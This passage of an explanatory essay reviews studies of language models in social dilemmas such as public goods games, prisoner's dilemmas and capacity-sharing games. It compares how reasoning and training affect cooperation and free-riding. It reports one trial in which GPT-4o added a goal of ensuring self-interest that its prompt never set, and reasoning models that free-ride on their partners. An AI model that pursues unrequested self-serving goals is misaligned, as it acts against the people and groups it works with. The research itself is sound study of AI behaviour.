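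The comparison is cleanest when one model plays with its reasoning switched on and then off. Two separate models are harder to compare, because the extra training that produces a reasoning model may also change what it tends to choose. (A model may not want anything in the way a person does. Its "values" here are only the preferences that its choices reveal.)

### The public goods game

Many of these experiments use the public goods game, a social dilemma for two or more players. In the version used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing.

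| Other players who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A contribution of 100 becomes 200, but the contributor gets back only 50. Contributing therefore always costs a player 50, but each player ends up with 200 if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. More generally, with n players and a pot multiplied by m, the game is a social dilemma whenever m is more than 1 and less than n.

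### Models that reasoned their way out of contributing

Li and Shirado explained the rules in their prompt and described everything else, such as preferable strategies and future interaction, as uncertain. They didn't tell the model to earn as much as it could. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length unless asked, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. Five or six steps produced most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

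They then compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials for each model and game. For each pair, the table shows how often the model without reasoning cooperated, then how often the model with reasoning did.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
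| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on (Anthropic) | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The Claude pair is the only one that is clearly a single model with reasoning switched on or off, and its results changed least. But the effect was large in the experiment with written steps, which also used a single model. This may be because a model that reasons more can add a goal as well as work out consequences. In one trial, GPT-4o divided the problem into five steps, and the last included ensuring self-interest, which the prompt had never mentioned.

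Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating almost all the time, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58% and ended below 50%. The o1 models earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding, but the more o1 models a group had, the less it earned overall. On average, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. (These totals seem to count only what the group gained by contributing, which could be at most 4,000.)

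### Paying to punish and reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would enforce cooperation if they could. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared within the group. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

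Most models played five full games, but the two most expensive, o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, played only one each. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and almost never free-rode. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. o1-mini joined the group with punishments and rewards only 28% of the time.

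Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations of each decision. Models whose cooperation grew over the game cited cooperation in 92% of their explanations for contributions, compared with 28% for o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. But the cooperative models also mentioned maximising their payoff in 85% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model, wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and so its own. This is doubtful because, if all seven copies are in one group, each token returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, to the copy that contributes it. Contributing all 20 loses about 15 tokens unless rewards or avoided punishments make up the difference. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from bad arithmetic, which better reasoning would correct.

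One reasoning model does not fit the paper's title. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose with each setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 to 37.0. Seven copies that contributed nothing and punished nobody would have earned 40 each a round. On the high setting, the copies presumably lost more from punishing each other than they gained from cooperating. That setting had only one run, so the result could easily be a fluke.

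### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models have behaved differently. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Some partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to tempt the model to keep cooperating while they came out ahead.

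The newer models cooperated 52–57% of the time overall, about as often as the most cooperative of the older ones. But they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones, which is close to what a sensible player would do in a long relationship.

De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which a player does best by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner's defection. The newer ones always cooperated. The older models had misunderstood their own interests, so greater ability removed a pointless conflict.

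In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when partners could no longer retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 cooperated reliably only when told that its partner had a good reputation. All three had shown in the harmony game that they could work out which choice had the higher payoff, so they more likely differ in the preferences they learned in training than in how well they reason.

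A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. Knowing which company made a model helped more in predicting how much it cooperated than knowing its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

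Three of Affonso's pairs of models differ mainly in reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with thinking off and 39.3% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. DeepSeek's V3 cooperated 31.0% of the time, and its reasoning model, R1, 36.6%. These differences are much smaller than those Li and Shirado found. However, Affonso's models could write out some reasoning in their visible answers even with thinking off, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning.

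More capable models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company. Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69–72% of the time, compared with about 40% for Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-5 Mini. However, the larger models had partners that were easier to cooperate with. They played only scripted partners, once each, while the small models also played each other, and some of the small models hardly ever cooperated.

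It is fairer to compare only the rounds that followed a partner's cooperation. In those rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 65% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 11%. The gap remains, so the choice of partners doesn't explain all of it. Some models don't fit the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.3 cooperated less than the older GPT-4.1.

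### Competing for scarce capacity

In another kind of game, the danger is that too many agents do the same thing at once. Seven agents in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) competed for a resource that could serve C of them at a time, like cars sharing a few charging points. Each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If no more than C agents tried, those who tried gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the system was overloaded and the scores were reversed.

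The simplest agents tried at random, with probability C/7. The more sophisticated ones used small language models to forecast demand, and each had a setting that determined whether it tended to follow its forecast or do the opposite. Johnson then added learning, which adjusted this setting, and finally a rule that grouped agents with similar settings.

The coin-tossers had the fewest overloads when C was below about half the number of agents, but above that the sophisticated agents had almost none. The sophisticated agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner, so about three or four of them tried at a time. One group of three is enough to overload a resource that serves two, but a resource that serves five has room for a whole group and the loner. The coin-tossers' overload rate depends much less on C. By the binomial formula, it is 32% when C is 2 and 36% when C is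 5.

Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on the ratio of capacity to agents. But the experiment is weak evidence about intelligence. The language models were tiny, from about the generation of GPT-2, and did no written reasoning. "Sophistication" meant having varied models, a learning rule and a grouping rule. Even under scarcity, sophistication did not always hurt, since adding the grouping rule reduced overloads by 12 percentage points when C was 2. The simplest agents also had much of the answer built in, because the coin's odds matched the capacity.

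Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the overload. When C was 1, the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time, and agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of their rounds. An agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, so most of those wins were rounds in which the agent never got the resource.

A companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), used larger commercial models. When four agents shared a resource that served two, groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller models 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a fair coin, the figure would have been 31.25%. One explanation is that capable models reason alike from the same history and so make the same move. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the groups also differed in other ways, such as the personalities that the prompts assigned. Personality had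 a large effect in groups of three larger models sharing a resource that served one, where cautious agents overloaded it 25% of the time and optimistic ones 89%.

Other evidence on scarcity and abundance is mixed. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents earn energy by doing jobs, halving the number of jobs made the larger models drop out sooner, while three small models stayed active throughout. Abundance doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that agents can leave new capacity idle.

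### What causes the drop in cooperation?

At least four things could explain why some reasoning models cooperate less. The table shows how an experiment could tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What to vary, with the rest fixed | Result to expect if this is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning itself | How long one model reasons | Cooperation falls as reasoning grows |
| Training | The extra training given to copies of one model | Copies differ even when they reason equally long |
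| The goal | Whether the prompt asks for the most points for oneself or for the group | Reasoning reduces cooperation with the first goal and increases it with the second |
| Textbook knowledge | Whether the game looks familiar | The drop shrinks when the game is disguised |

De Melo and colleagues recommend the experiment in the first row because their two sets of models differed in size and training as well as reasoning. The evidence from single models is inconsistent. Cooperation dropped a lot in GPT-4o, slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and hardly at all in Haiku 4.5. If reasoning by itself made agents selfish, the effect should not vary this much.

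The evidence that training affects cooperation is stronger, because models from different companies behave so differently in the same game. Training could also affect how models respond to a partner's past behaviour. According to the title of *Coopshift* (2026), post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, worsens a harmful effect of memory on cooperation.

The goal matters because a payoff table doesn't determine what to maximise. Mori and Johnson told their agents to maximise their own payoff, so agents that played selfishly were partly following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, but they asked for "the best strategy" and showed agents their rank, which may have suggested a competition. If a model takes "best" to mean the most points for itself, better reasoning will lead it to free-ride in a single round, but if it takes "best"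 to mean the most points for the group, better reasoning will lead it to contribute, since each 100 points contributed in Li and Shirado's game becomes 200.

Familiarity with the games may also affect the results, because models have probably read many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, though in only one run. Different studies get very different results from the same model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, where the cooperative option was to give points to a partner. It cooperated 8% of the time in Affonso's games, which mostly lasted ten rounds and labelled the options with neutral letters. The model had no built-in reasoning in either study, so something about the games or their wording changed its cooperation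 more than reasoning did in most of the pairs.

Understanding a dilemma is not enough to resolve it, either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models on sharing a resource that regrows if agents don't take too much. GPT-4o and o3 answered questions about the resource accurately and sustained it for a long time. But o4-mini sustained it less well than they did, even though it answered several kinds of question almost perfectly.

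### Repeated play, communication and contracts

Repetition gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, as it did for the more intelligent students at Warwick. The newer models cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time, which suggests that they can respond to this incentive. Li and Shirado's o1 groups did not, but they were never told that more rounds would follow, so they had little reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

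Seeing more of the past can also make models less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many earlier rounds models could see. Without written reasoning, Llama 4 Scout contributed every time in a public goods game when it saw no history, but only 70% of the time when it saw 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost every time, however much history it saw. With reasoning switched off, some models' cooperation also varied widely from run to run, so less reasoning doesn't reliably produce a better partner.

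Guzman Piedrahita's agents could not talk to each other, and neither could Mori and Johnson's, so these experiments are less informative about communication. Simpler information may also help. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar their opponent is can lead them to cooperate. This resembles the program described earlier that cooperates only with copies of itself, although a model that is only told about the similarity has weaker evidence of it than a program that can read its opponent's code.

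Enforceable agreements should work better with models that reason well. As with the fishing crews, a large enough fine would make cooperating the better choice even for a selfish player. In the four-player game, the fine would have to be above 50 points. A model that now calculates that it should free-ride would then conclude that it should contribute. It might also understand the contract better. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests several ways of sustaining cooperation among models, raises the possibility that contracts are too complicated for less capable ones.

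Models still have to agree to the contract, and o1-mini mostly stayed out of the group that could punish free-riders. A direct test would be to offer a contract to the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and record whether it signs and whether it then contributes.
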